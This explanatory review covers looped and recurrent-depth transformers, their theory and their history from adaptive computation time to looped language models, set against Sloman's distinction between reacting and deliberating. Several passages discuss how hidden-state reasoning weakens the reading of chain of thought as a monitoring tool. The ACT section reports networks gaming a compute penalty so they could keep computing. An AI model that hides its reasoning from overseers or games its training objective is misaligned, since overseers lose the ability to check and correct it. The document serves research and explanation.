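# Recurrent-Depth and Looped Transformers: Can a Language Model Deliberate Without Writing?

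## One pass, written reasoning and the difference between reacting and deliberating

A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth transformer, is a language model that runs some of its layers several times before it produces each word. Most language models have a fixed stack of layers and go through it once per word. When a problem needs more steps than the stack provides, such a model generates intermediate text, takes it back as input and continues. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or written reasoning. A looped model can take extra steps without generating any text. The idea is several years old, but it became a public controversy in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used it in its Astra model. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that people are worried because developers read chains of thought to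 catch bad behaviour, and a model that does more of its work internally has less need to write.

The controversy rests on an older question about what kind of process goes on in such a network. A single pass through the layers looks like reacting, while a page of written reasoning looks like deliberating. Looping might remove this distinction, change where it falls, or leave it as it was.

A prompt lists eleven links between twelve points, in jumbled order: M–B, C–D, A–K, F–E, T–H, R–F, K–C, E–G, B–T, C–R, F–M. The model must say whether a path leads from A to H. One does, through eight links: A–K–C–R–F–M–B–T–H. The other three links lead to dead ends. Removing any one of the eight would change the answer to no, so the answer depends on the whole chain. Computer scientists call the points vertices, the links edges and the problem graph connectivity. They use it to represent reasoning in many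 steps because a chain of implications, such as "A implies K, K implies C", has the same structure.

### What happens in one forward pass

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. These vectors, one per token position, make up the hidden state. The model's layers update the hidden state one after another, and a run from the prompt to a prediction of the next token is called a forward pass.

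Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. At every position it computes a query, a key and a value from the hidden state, each a shorter vector. It scores the query at one position against the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights, and takes the weighted average of the corresponding values. In the graph prompt, attention that matches equal letters could connect the entry K–C with the earlier entry A–K, bringing A and C together for later layers to use. The other part, the feedforward network, works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector already there, so the hidden state is a running sum of the layers' contributions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and picks the next token from those scores.

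No position attends to later ones, so adding a token at the end doesn't change the computation for earlier tokens. Models therefore store the keys and values that each layer computed for earlier tokens in a KV cache, and compute only the new position. However, each layer can read only the keys and values from the same layer. Layer 10 at the new position reads what layer 10 computed at earlier positions, from hidden states that had passed through nine layers. It can't use what layer 30 computed for an earlier token through the cache.

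In a standard transformer, information moves across positions and up through the layers, so the number of layers sets the longest chain of dependent steps in a pass. A longer prompt adds parallel work but does not lengthen this chain. The model uses the same number of layers to decide whether A connects to K, which a single entry answers, as to decide whether A connects to H.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, start from an earlier theoretical result that, under standard conjectures of complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve connectivity for graphs of every size. They then calculate how large a graph a fixed number of layers can handle. By their construction, 32 layers are enough in principle for graphs of up to 128 vertices, and 80 layers for graphs of about two billion. Twelve vertices are well within the range of a single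 pass with the right weights, so the eight-edge puzzle illustrates what it means for a problem to need serial steps but does not prove that one pass must fail. The construction does not show whether training finds such weights. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) cites one study in which frontier models came close to perfect accuracy on small graphs, and another in which transformers had more trouble learning the task as the graphs grew.

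Questions about ordinary facts give more direct evidence of a shortage. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" Language models can answer this by writing that the performer is John Lennon and that his spouse is Yoko Ono, but they often fail when they have to give the name immediately. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports better results from later models. Without written reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly. Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, better than the newer Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the percentages are dated. The drop from two steps to three is more interesting, since the models already had the facts that the questions drew on.

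### Feeding back text, or feeding back the hidden state

Written reasoning lets a model apply more layers in sequence than its stack contains. In the graph puzzle, a model that works step by step generates "A connects to K", then "K connects to C", and so on to H. Each generated token becomes input to the first layer in the next pass. A result that took the whole stack to produce is then available at layer 1, so the next pass can apply every layer to it. If each of the eight lines takes five tokens, the model makes about forty passes before it answers. With 32 layers, the longest possible chain of dependent layer applications grows from 32 to about 1,300.

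In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base a safety argument on this architecture. In a standard transformer, information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the chain of thought, so any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through text at some point, and the text acts as working memory. An overseer who reads it will therefore find at least part of the reasoning behind a difficult act. The argument covers only tasks that need long serial chains, and it allows that other relevant reasoning may go unwritten. It also does not guarantee that people can understand the text, although at present they mostly can.

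Experiments with small transformers suggest that written steps are useful. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) describes models that learned to decide whether one vertex can be reached from another in random directed graphs with 5 to 35 vertices. The models had a scratchpad whose length grew in proportion to the number of edges times the logarithm of the number of vertices, which is roughly the length of the edge list. They reached perfect accuracy at every graph size. The paper also proves that, for one family of graphs and an idealised form of attention, the written steps cannot be shorter than this by more than a constant factor.

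Written reasoning is also a narrow channel, because a choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the hidden state at a single position holds thousands of numbers. Most of what the top layer computed is lost when it is converted into a token, although the model can still use the KV cache at each layer when it processes later tokens.

A looped transformer sends the hidden state itself back down. Its layers fall into a prelude, which runs once, a core, which runs repeatedly, and a coda, which runs once at the end and leads to the prediction. When the hidden state leaves the last layer of the core, it goes back into the first, at every token position, and no token comes in between. Each application of the core is a loop. In the notation of Merrill and Sabharwal, a model with *s* prelude layers, *r* core layers and *t* coda layers that loops *d* times carries out

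*s* + *r* × *d* + *t*

layer applications. This total is the effective depth. Four layers in the prelude, eight in the core and four in the coda make sixteen layers' worth of weights; with six loops they give an effective depth of 4 + 48 + 4 = 56. On connectivity the extra depth can go a long way, since a proof in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) needs a number of loops that grows only with the logarithm of the graph's size.

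Written reasoning and looping both add serial steps. *Turbo Connection* (2026) summarises earlier theory that attributes the success of written reasoning to this increase in effective depth. It also cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers found that manually inserting a hidden state from a higher layer into a lower one could correct failures of reasoning. At least some of those failures seem to have occurred because the model computed a result in a layer above the ones that needed it. Both text and a loop can return such a result to the lower layers, but only text leaves a record that people can read without special tools. This is why Korbak and colleagues list architectures with greater serial depth in hidden states among the threats to monitoring.

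### Three kinds of repetition

The word "loop" is confusing here because a modern AI system repeats computation on three scales, and people use similar words for all of them.

| Repetition | What runs again | What carries over | What people can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over depth | The core layers, within one forward pass | The hidden state at each position | Nothing directly |
| Over tokens | The forward pass, once for each generated token | The text so far and the KV cache | The text |
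| Over actions | A stretch of generation followed by an act, such as running a program | The transcript and any changes to files or other surroundings | The transcript and the effects of the acts |

Looped transformers add repetition over depth, which is what "recurrent depth" means. Recurrent neural networks, an older family of language models, instead repeat over tokens, passing a hidden vector from each word to the next. The "agent loop" that programmers talk about is repetition over actions, and a system that uses an ordinary transformer can have one.

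The three kinds of repetition are nested, with loops inside tokens and tokens inside actions. Suppose a coding agent takes fifty actions to fix a bug, generates 400 tokens before each, and uses a model that loops six times per token. The core runs 120,000 times, but never more than six times in a row without a token in between. If the agent runs a command, gets an error message and tries a different command, the transcript shows that it changed course between actions, but not whether anything comparable happened between the second loop and the sixth.

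### Sloman on reacting and deliberating

Well before transformers existed, Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, drew a distinction between reactive and deliberative mechanisms that was meant to cover animals, people and machines. Sloman (2010), in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, complains that researchers use both words inconsistently. Some reserve "reactive" for systems without internal state, which he thinks makes the category nearly useless, since even the simplest organisms learn and have changing needs. In his usage, a reactive system can sense and alter its own internal states as well as its surroundings, but it cannot represent possible situations that it does not currently sense, or sequences of possible actions. His examples include systems that run feed-forward neural networks. He notes that a purely reactive robot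 can still find its way round an obstacle, and that most organisms have only reactive mechanisms.

Some reactive systems choose between responses. A threat may trigger both fighting and fleeing in an animal, and a winner-takes-all mechanism then selects one. Sloman calls this "proto-deliberative" and objects to calling it deliberation. A fully deliberative system can construct sequences of possible actions, or rival hypotheses or predictions, describe how they differ, and choose among them. These structures vary in form and complexity, and the system builds them instead of having its sensors trigger them. There are many intermediate cases.

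An earlier paper, Sloman's *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion* (2001), describes deliberation as "what if" reasoning, in which a system considers alternatives, evaluates them, and selects or rejects them. This process relies on a reusable short-term memory. Sloman gives the example of comparing ways to travel to a conference before he bought the tickets. He also notes that reactive systems can be very powerful when one internal reaction triggers another.

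In the graph puzzle, a mechanism could mark A, then mark every neighbour of a marked vertex, and repeat until H has a mark or the marks stop spreading. It finds the path in eight rounds, each of which depends on the one before. But it never represents a route as a possibility or selects one over another, so on Sloman's account it looks like a chain of reactions. A different mechanism might hold both branches, C–D and C–R, extend them, and drop C–D when it reaches a dead end. It would give the same answer, but in a way that is closer to what Sloman means by deliberation.

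So we cannot tell the two apart by whether the answer is correct. Sloman argues more generally in the 2001 paper that infinitely many architectures could in principle produce any given lifetime of behaviour. But he adds that a purely reactive equivalent of a human being would probably need a brain too large to fit in the physical universe. Success on a huge variety of new graphs would therefore be good evidence against a stored table of answers, but no evidence against the spreading marks.

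The wiring diagram also doesn't settle whether a looped transformer deliberates. Merrill and Sabharwal note that unrolling a looped transformer with a fixed number of loops gives an ordinary deeper transformer whose layers share weights. This is a feed-forward network, which Sloman lists as an example of a reactive mechanism. But Sloman also holds that every deliberative mechanism has to run on reactive ones, so being feed-forward doesn't rule out deliberation. Whether the model deliberates depends on how the process running on the wiring is organised, and finding that out requires looking at the hidden states.

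### Four working tests

Four tests make the distinction usable for networks of this kind:

- Serial dependence: later steps use the results of earlier steps.
- Comparison: the system holds alternatives and compares them before it commits to one.
- Effort: the amount of computation follows the difficulty of the problem.
- Revision: intermediate results remain available, and later steps can change them.

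The comparison test comes directly from Sloman and is the core of his definition. To pass it in the graph puzzle, a network would have to represent both branches at C at the same time and use those representations to choose which one to pursue. Having two candidate answers with different scores would not be enough, since a winner-takes-all mechanism has those too.

The idea of revision comes partly from Sloman. The reusable memory in the 2001 paper covers keeping intermediate results, and the 2010 paper mentions manipulating and storing hypothetical structures. The explicit requirement that later steps be able to correct earlier results is an addition to his account.

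Serial dependence and effort are working tests that do not come from Sloman. Serial dependence is included because a process whose steps don't use one another's results is not reasoning in several steps, however many layers it has. Sloman's chained reactions show that it is not sufficient. Effort is included because a standard pass uses the same number of layers on every question, while a looped model could vary the number. Varying effort is not sufficient for deliberation either, since the spreading marks take one round to get from A to K and eight to get from A to H without deliberating. Effort must also vary with difficulty, so a rule that assigns loops by prompt length alone does not pass the test.

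The revision test raises a problem specific to loops, because the same layers write into the same running sum each time round. What a layer wrote in one loop is still there when it runs again and can interfere with the new result. In their proofs, Merrill and Sabharwal have to design the layers by hand to reset old intermediate values to zero and update the ones worth keeping. The architecture doesn't do this by itself, so a trained network would have to learn it.

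## 2016 to 2022: networks that learn how long to compute

A looped network needs a rule for when to stop. The simplest rule fixes the number of loops in advance, but then an easy input gets as much computation as a hard one. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers tried several ways to vary the number, first in recurrent networks and then in transformers. They got their most striking results with small image-processing networks that solved mazes.

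### Adaptive Computation Time

A recurrent network normally updates its hidden state once for each item of input. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let the network update several times before moving to the next item, which adds repetition over depth. An earlier design had halting neurons, but no training signal reached the decision to halt. Graves wanted training to improve that decision gradually, which is difficult because a network either takes another step or doesn't.

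His method, known as ACT, adds a halting unit, which produces a number between 0 and 1 after each update. The network keeps a running total of these numbers and stops when the total reaches 1 − ε, where ε is a small constant (0.01 in his experiments) that makes it possible to stop after one update. Each number also serves as the weight of that update. The last update instead gets the remainder, which is whatever brings the weights to exactly 1. The network then outputs the weighted average of its answers after every update. Suppose it is estimating the probability that the answer to a question is yes:

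| Update | Halting unit | Running total | Weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.2, so stop | 0.2 (remainder) | 0.9 |

The output is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.60. The third update moved the estimate to 0.9, but that estimate has a weight of only 0.2.

With no limit on computing, the network would tend to go on as long as it could. Graves therefore added a penalty to the training loss,

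τ × (*N* + *R*),

where *N* is the number of updates, *R* is the remainder and τ sets the price of computing. In the example, *N* + *R* is 3.2. Training can lower *R* smoothly by raising the earlier halting values, but *N* changes in jumps. If the second halting value rises to 0.68, the cost is 3.02. At 0.69 the total reaches 0.99, the network stops after two updates with a remainder of 0.7, and the cost drops to 2.70. *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017) plots a jump of this kind. Graves ignored the jumps and treated *N* as constant when he calculated how to adjust the weights.

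He also tried penalising the expected number of updates, but the networks learned to avoid the penalty. They set the first halting value just below the threshold, which kept the expected number small but let them continue computing. They also made the numbers in the final state so large that it dominated the average despite its tiny weight.

ACT worked well on artificial tasks. In one, the network received 64 numbers at once and had to decide whether the count of ones was odd. Without ACT it was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With penalties of 0.03 or less, the average error fell below 5%, and in the more successful networks the number of updates grew roughly in line with the number of bits to be counted. On addition, the most efficient networks took about one update per digit. This is fairly direct evidence that networks can use more updates on harder problems,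 although the match was uneven. On a task of chained logical operations, some networks used more than ten updates on a single operation, the easiest case. Results also depended heavily on τ, which the experimenter had to choose by hand.

The results were less encouraging for text, where ACT hardly changed the network's error in predicting Wikipedia articles character by character. The network made more updates at the spaces between words, and still more at commas and full stops. But it made no extra updates on random ID numbers, which are hard to predict no matter how much the network computes. The number of updates seems to have depended on how much further computation would help, and not just on uncertainty about the next character.

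### The Universal Transformer

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) brought variable computation to the transformer. The model replaces the stack of different layers with a single block of attention and feedforward computation, applied repeatedly at all positions. An added signal encodes the loop number, so the block can behave differently on the first loop and the fifth. In one version, each position has its own ACT halting unit. When a position halts, the model copies its state forward unchanged while the others continue, and looping ends when the last position halts.

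The word "universal" comes from the theory of computation, where a universal machine is one that can run any program. A fixed number of layers limits how many sequential steps a network can take, but a Universal Transformer avoids this limit if its number of loops grows with the length of the input. Given enough memory, it can then simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Dehghani and colleagues argue for this by showing that, with suitable settings, the model becomes a Neural GPU, an earlier network that they consider universal. The model doesn't have to learn when to halt, because running one loop per input token is enough.

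One test was bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of question about short stories. A standard transformer trained on all 20 together got more than 5% of answers wrong on 12 of them. The Universal Transformer stayed at or below 5% on all 20. The version with halting averaged 2.3 loops per position on questions that needed one fact from the story, 3.1 on those that needed two and 3.8 on those that needed three. The three-fact stories were also much longer, but length alone would not explain the increase, because many positions in them halted after one or two loops and only a few continued.

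Dehghani and colleagues measured perplexity on LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage several sentences long. Perplexity is lower when the model gives the right word a higher probability. The standard transformer scored 7,321, a Universal Transformer with six fixed loops scored 319, and one with halting scored 142. The halting model averaged about eight loops, so the researchers also trained models with eight and nine fixed loops, which scored 202 and 239. Extra loops therefore don't explain the whole gain, and the researchers suggest that halting helped by limiting computation at some positions.

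The model was much less impressive on long inputs. After training on strings of 40 digits, it copied 35% of 400-digit strings without error, against 3% for the standard transformer, but it got only 2% of additions right. In English–German translation, a version without halting beat the standard transformer by 0.9 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Adding halting made the translations slightly worse.

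Sharing weights across layers doesn't by itself let a model vary how long it computes. *ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) shared one set of weights across all the layers of BERT, a Google model for analysing text, to save memory. Together with smaller word vectors, this cut the large version from 334 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to 18 million. But that version had no halting rule and always ran 24 layers. In a smaller version, sharing lowered the average test score by between 1.5 and 2.5 points. The hidden states also oscillated from layer to layer instead of settling, so there is little reason to expect that running ALBERT for longer would improve its answers.

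### Deep equilibrium models

In other networks, the hidden state approaches a fixed point, which another loop leaves unchanged. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019) noticed this in many weight-sharing networks and, in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, proposed solving for the fixed point directly.

Suppose the hidden state is a single number *z*, the input is *x*, and the block computes

*f*(*z*, *x*) = 0.5*z* + *x*.

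If *x* = 3 and the state starts at 0, successive loops give 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625, approaching 6. Solving *z* = 0.5*z* + 3 gives 6 directly. A real network's equation can't be solved with algebra, so Bai and colleagues use a numerical method that guesses a state, measures how much the block would change it, and improves the guess.

The example also shows why the input has to enter at every loop. If the block computed only 0.5*z* and the input set only the starting value, the state would shrink toward 0 whatever the input was. ACT supplied the input at each update, while the Universal Transformer supplied it only at the start. Bai and colleagues returned to supplying it at every loop, which they call input injection.

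The main practical advantage of equilibrium models was that they needed less memory to train. Ordinary training stores the intermediate states of every layer to work out how each weight affected the result. An equilibrium model can work this out from the fixed point instead. In the example, differentiating both sides of *z* = *az* + *x*, where *a* is the weight 0.5, gives d*z*/d*a* = *z*/(1 − *a*) = 12, without using 3, 4.5 or any other intermediate value. On a language-modelling test, a medium-sized equilibrium transformer matched a 16-layer transformer (perplexity 24.2 against 24.3) with 2.7 gigabytes of memory instead of 8.5. But equilibrium models were slow, taking 2.8 times as long to train as an 18-layer transformer and 1.8 times as long to run. *Revisiting Implicit Models* (2023) found that simpler weight-sharing networks could beat them on both speed and accuracy at classifying images.

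An equilibrium model can vary how long it computes without a halting unit, because it runs until its state stops changing. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes that how long this takes depends partly on the difficulty of the input. But the answer depends only on the fixed point, which different numerical methods can reach through different intermediate states. These states may only be the solver's successive approximations, so a long run of them is weak evidence that the model is reasoning in steps.

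### PonderNet

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, returned to learned halting and treated it as a matter of chance. After each step the network produces λ, the probability of stopping now given that it has not stopped before. The probability of stopping at step *n* is then

*p*ₙ = λₙ × (1 − λ₁) × … × (1 − λₙ₋₁).

With the same numbers as before (0.3, 0.5 and 0.4), the probabilities for the first three steps are 0.3, 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14. The remaining 0.21 goes to later steps.

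ACT averages the answers and scores the average, whereas PonderNet scores the answer at each step and averages the scores, so an answer has to be good by itself at any step where the network is likely to stop. After training, the network decides whether to continue by making a random draw after each step. Banino and colleagues also replaced the penalty on computing with a term that pulls the stopping probabilities towards a chosen distribution. This keeps some probability on every number of steps, so the network keeps trying different numbers during training. The distribution did not have to be chosen precisely, since the network still settled on about three steps when the chosen average was ten.

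The PonderNet paper repeated Graves's odd-or-even task, training on inputs with up to 48 bits to count and testing on inputs with 49 to 96. On the test inputs, PonderNet was almost always right and raised its average from about three steps to five, while ACT did no better than chance. On bAbI, PonderNet needed 1,658 steps and the Universal Transformer needed 10,161.

PonderNet-style halting proved less reliable in later looped transformers. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that, on binary addition, it was sensitive to the order of the training data and often collapsed to a nearly deterministic stopping point. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) uses a simpler rule: an extra output estimates the probability that the current answer is correct, and the model stops when that estimate passes one half. Learned exits in the larger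 looped language models of 2025 and 2026 belong to the same line of work.

### Mazes, prefix sums and overthinking

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, asked whether a network trained on easy problems could solve harder ones by running longer. Their networks were convolutional, so each layer combined information from neighbouring points of an image or string. Each network ran a small prelude, then looped a block of four such layers, then ran a small coda.

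One task was prefix sums, in which each output bit is 1 if the input up to that point contains an odd number of ones, so 1, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 1, 1, 0. The networks trained on 32-bit strings. On 40-bit strings they got between 25% and 35% right with 9 to 11 loops, and more than 90% with extra loops. Networks without looping reached at most 53%, even with as many as 528 layers. In the maze task, networks trained on 9×9 mazes with 20 loops solved about half of 13×13 mazes, and five more loops at test time raised this above 70%. Gains were modest on chess puzzles harder than those in training.

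The answers after each loop looked like progress towards a solution. On prefix sums, the network settled the early bits first, then the later ones. In one maze, the answer after the fourth loop had two routes leading out from the start, and by the seventh only the right one remained. But by the ninth, a few pixels had changed and the answer was wrong again. To avoid such errors, Schwarzschild and colleagues used the answer from the loop with the highest confidence.

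In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), Bansal, Emam and colleagues ran the earlier networks for far more loops than in training. Accuracy rose, then fell, and sometimes collapsed completely, a problem they named overthinking. They made two changes to address it. The first, recall, joins a copy of the original problem to the hidden state at every loop. The second is a training procedure that runs the network for a random number of loops, treats the result as a new starting point, and trains the network to reach the solution from there in another random number of loops. This discourages the network from learning behaviour tied to a particular loop number.

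| Test, after training on 32 bits or 9×9 mazes with at most 30 loops | Earlier networks | With both changes |
|---|---|---|
| 512-bit prefix sums | 0% | 97%, after about 200 loops |
| 59×59 mazes | Complete failure | 97% |

With 2,000 loops, the new networks also solved 74 of 100 201×201 mazes, and 20 of the failures had only one wrong pixel. Recall made the largest difference. No version without it solved the 59×59 mazes, while networks with recall but ordinary training solved 83% of them. On the chess puzzles, the networks needed both changes to stay accurate over many loops.

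Recall works for much the same reason as input injection in an equilibrium model. Without it, the hidden state is the network's only record of the problem, and each loop can distort that record slightly. With recall, the network receives the original problem again at every loop and can use it to correct errors in the hidden state. Bansal and colleagues tested this by replacing the hidden state with zeros after the network had solved a maze, and the network solved it again. When they gave it one maze as input and a hidden state from another, it solved the input maze. The change in the hidden state from one loop to the next also shrank, as it does near a fixed point, but exploded without recall. Huginn, a language model from 2025, also uses recall.

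These recoveries meet part of the revision test, since later loops can correct an earlier result. They don't show that the network keeps its intermediate results and uses them, because it recovered just as well after losing them all. Bansal and colleagues note that their networks need no halting rule, since they converge and extra loops do no harm. But with a large preset number of loops, an easy maze takes as much computation as a hard one of the same size. Penalising run time in the training loss didn't easily fix this. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained that way solved about 72% of the 512-bit strings and none of the 59×59 mazes.

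### What "thinking longer" came to mean

The maze results encouraged people to believe that a network could learn a general procedure from easy examples and then solve harder ones by running more loops, without further training. The evidence for this is strong for mazes and prefix sums. Schwarzschild and colleagues went further and wrote that their networks "appear to deliberate on a problem until it is solved", although they did not claim that the mechanism resembles a human brain's.

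The two routes in the maze look like the comparison of alternatives that Sloman requires, but they could also appear without any comparison. The method that generated the mazes normally leaves only one route between any two points, so a network could solve a maze by repeatedly erasing dead ends until only the path remained. Each erasure would be a local reaction to the neighbouring squares, and the picture after each loop would still show several routes narrowing to one. The published outputs aren't enough to distinguish this from a process that holds two routes and chooses between them.

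Later work also questioned how general the learned procedures were. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, found signs of goal misgeneralisation, where a network learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. More varied training mazes fixed some failures but did not improve performance on harder mazes. Generalising from easy to hard problems is still an open problem, and *DART* (2026) proposes a new training method for it on the grounds that wrong solutions vastly outnumber right ones.

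### Why fixed depth prevailed for language

Language models kept using stacks of different layers, mainly because looping a layer reduces the number of parameters without reducing computation. One layer looped twelve times needs about as much computation as twelve different layers but has a twelfth of the parameters, so it has much less room to store facts about words and the world. Making the layer about 3.5 times as wide would restore the parameters, since they grow with the square of the width, but each loop would then require about twelve times as much computation. Having fewer parameters hardly matters for solving mazes, which takes little stored knowledge, but predicting text takes a great deal.

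The measurements fit this account. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that transformers that reuse weights did slightly better for a given number of parameters but needed more computation per parameter. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) trained ten kinds of model at several sizes and found that the ordinary transformer improved most reliably with scale. Its base-sized Universal Transformer used almost twice the computation of the base-sized standard model and scored 80.0 against 83.8 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. ALBERT's scores fell as it grew, perhaps partly because the version tested also shared weights between the parts that read and generate text.

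One remedy is to give the shared block many sub-networks, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. This adds parameters without adding much computation. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Universal Transformer*, used it to match strong translation models with half the computation and parameters. Csordás, Irie and colleagues (2024), in *MoEUT*, state that no earlier shared-layer transformer had been competitive at language modelling. Their model slightly outperformed standard transformers on tests of grammar and everyday physical knowledge.

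## 2023 to 2025: what a looped transformer can compute in principle

While large language models kept using a fixed stack of layers, several groups studied how much a small network gains from running its layers in a loop. Some chose the weights by hand and proved that the network could solve a given problem. Others trained small looped models and compared them with deeper models without loops.

### A transformer that runs programs

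Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, designed a transformer that works like a simple processor. They specified its weights directly, whereas Dehghani and colleagues had argued for the power of the Universal Transformer indirectly, by relating it to another network. The program is part of the input, so one fixed network can run any program that fits in the input.

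The input is divided into commands, memory for data, and a scratchpad where all the calculating happens. The scratchpad also holds an instruction pointer, the address of the next command. Each loop corresponds to one processor cycle, in which the network copies that command to the scratchpad, fetches the data it refers to, calculates, writes the result back to memory and updates the pointer.

Attention fetches the contents of a position by its address. Each address is a list of 1s and −1s, so 16 positions need addresses of four numbers. Multiplying two addresses entry by entry and adding the products gives 4 if they are the same and at most 2 if they differ. Attention scores queries against keys the same way, so with sharp enough weights it retrieves almost only the contents of the matching position.

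The network needs only one type of command, called SUBLEQ, which contains three addresses, *a*, *b* and *c*. It subtracts the number at *a* from the number at *b* and stores the result at *b*. If the result is zero or less, the pointer jumps to the command at *c*, and otherwise it moves to the next command. Programmers can translate any computer program into a series of these commands.

Suppose *a* holds 3 and *b* holds 7. Command 1 subtracts 3 from *b* and jumps to command 3 if the result is zero or less. Command 2 subtracts an empty cell from itself, which always gives zero, so it always jumps back to command 1. The number at *b* goes from 7 to 4, 1 and −2, and the pointer reaches command 3 after five loops. If *b* had started at 10, the program would have taken seven loops to get there. The number of loops a program needs can depend on the data, but in this design the user has to make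 sure the network runs long enough.

The SUBLEQ network has nine layers. With 13 layers, Giannou and colleagues could also invert matrices approximately and train a small neural network inside the transformer. A longer program needs more loops but no more layers. Only the width grows with the logarithm of the input length, because longer inputs need longer addresses.

Since a program can be a search that stores several routes and picks the best, nothing in the architecture prevents a looped transformer from comparing alternatives. But this is weak evidence about transformers in particular. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) proves a similar result for a looped 23-layer network without attention, so the power comes mostly from the loop. Giannou and colleagues also caution that their way of setting the weights has nothing in common with how people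 train language models.

### Learning to fit data by repetition

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, trained looped transformers to do in-context learning, which means working out a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the model's weights. Each prompt gave pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown function, and the model had to predict the output for a new input. The function changed from prompt to prompt.

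Their main case was linear regression, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. There is a direct formula for the best weights, but it requires inverting a matrix, which transformers find hard to learn. Gradient descent avoids this by starting with a guess and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the error. Suppose there is a single weight *w* and two examples, in which inputs of 1 and 2 gave outputs of 2 and 4. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent replaces *w* with

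*w* − 0.1 × [1 × (*w* − 2) + 2 × (2*w* − 4)] = 0.5*w* + 1.

Starting from 0, *w* becomes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching the right answer, 2. Each step repeats the same small calculation, which suits a loop. It also uses the examples, so Yang and colleagues added the prompt back to the hidden state at every loop, as in equilibrium models. Without this, their model went wrong soon after passing the number of loops used in training.

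The looped model had one layer and 0.79 million parameters, compared with 12 layers and 9.48 million parameters for the standard transformer. Each input had 20 numbers, and each prompt had 40 examples. Yang and colleagues ran 20 loops in training and scored the predictions from the last 15, which encouraged the model to reach a good answer and stay there. The looped model matched the standard transformer and came close to the direct formula.

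Looping reduced the number of parameters but not the amount of computation. A looped model trained with 12 loops, the same effective depth as the standard model, did worse, and in a separate test a single layer needed about 20 loops to match eight ordinary layers. For other functions, the researchers settled on 12 loops for small neural networks and 70 for decision trees. They suggested that the number of loops could measure how hard a task is for a transformer, but they chose it by hand for each type of task, so the model wasn't adjusting its own amount of computation.

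On regression problems where only 3 of about 20 inputs mattered, the looped model had lower error than the standard one. With 40 examples, its error was 0.0006, compared with 0.0017 for the standard model. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward simple solutions, which is plausible for a model with so few parameters.

They also trained a small network, called a probe, to read the best weights out of the hidden state. In the standard transformer, the probe did best around the tenth layer. In the looped model, it improved steadily from one loop to the next, which is consistent with each loop refining an estimate. Many methods of successive approximation would produce the same pattern, so this result doesn't show that the model uses gradient descent.

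### Depth without extra parameters

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) made the comparison more systematic in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*. They compared a block of *k* layers, looped *L* times, with two ordinary models. One had *kL* layers, which gave it the same effective depth but *L* times as many layer parameters. The other was the *k*-layer block run once.

They used three artificial tasks. The first was to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers and give the total immediately. The second was *p*-hop induction, in which the model starts at the last letter of a string. On each of *p* hops, it finds the previous occurrence of its current letter and moves to the letter just after it. In the string *cdaca*, the last letter is *a*. The previous *a* is followed by *c*, and the previous *c* is followed by *d*, so the answer after two hops is *d*. The third task was a symbolic version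 of school mathematics problems, in which each quantity depends on others and all arithmetic is modulo 7.

| Task | Full stack | One layer | One layer, looped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 100% (12 layers) | 0% | 99.6% (12 loops) |
| 32 hops in 256 letters | 99.6% (6 layers) | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 loops) |
| Mathematics problems | 73.2% (8 layers) | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 loops) |

Looping recovered almost all the benefit of the missing layers. These problems seem to need many steps but few different kinds of step. For addition, the researchers reported the best score from three training runs because they wanted to know what the models could express and found training somewhat erratic.

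The trained network followed 32 hops in only six loops, so it must have combined hops in some way instead of making one per loop. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a single layer can follow *p* hops in about log₂ *p* + 2 loops. For 32 hops that is seven, about as many as the trained network used.

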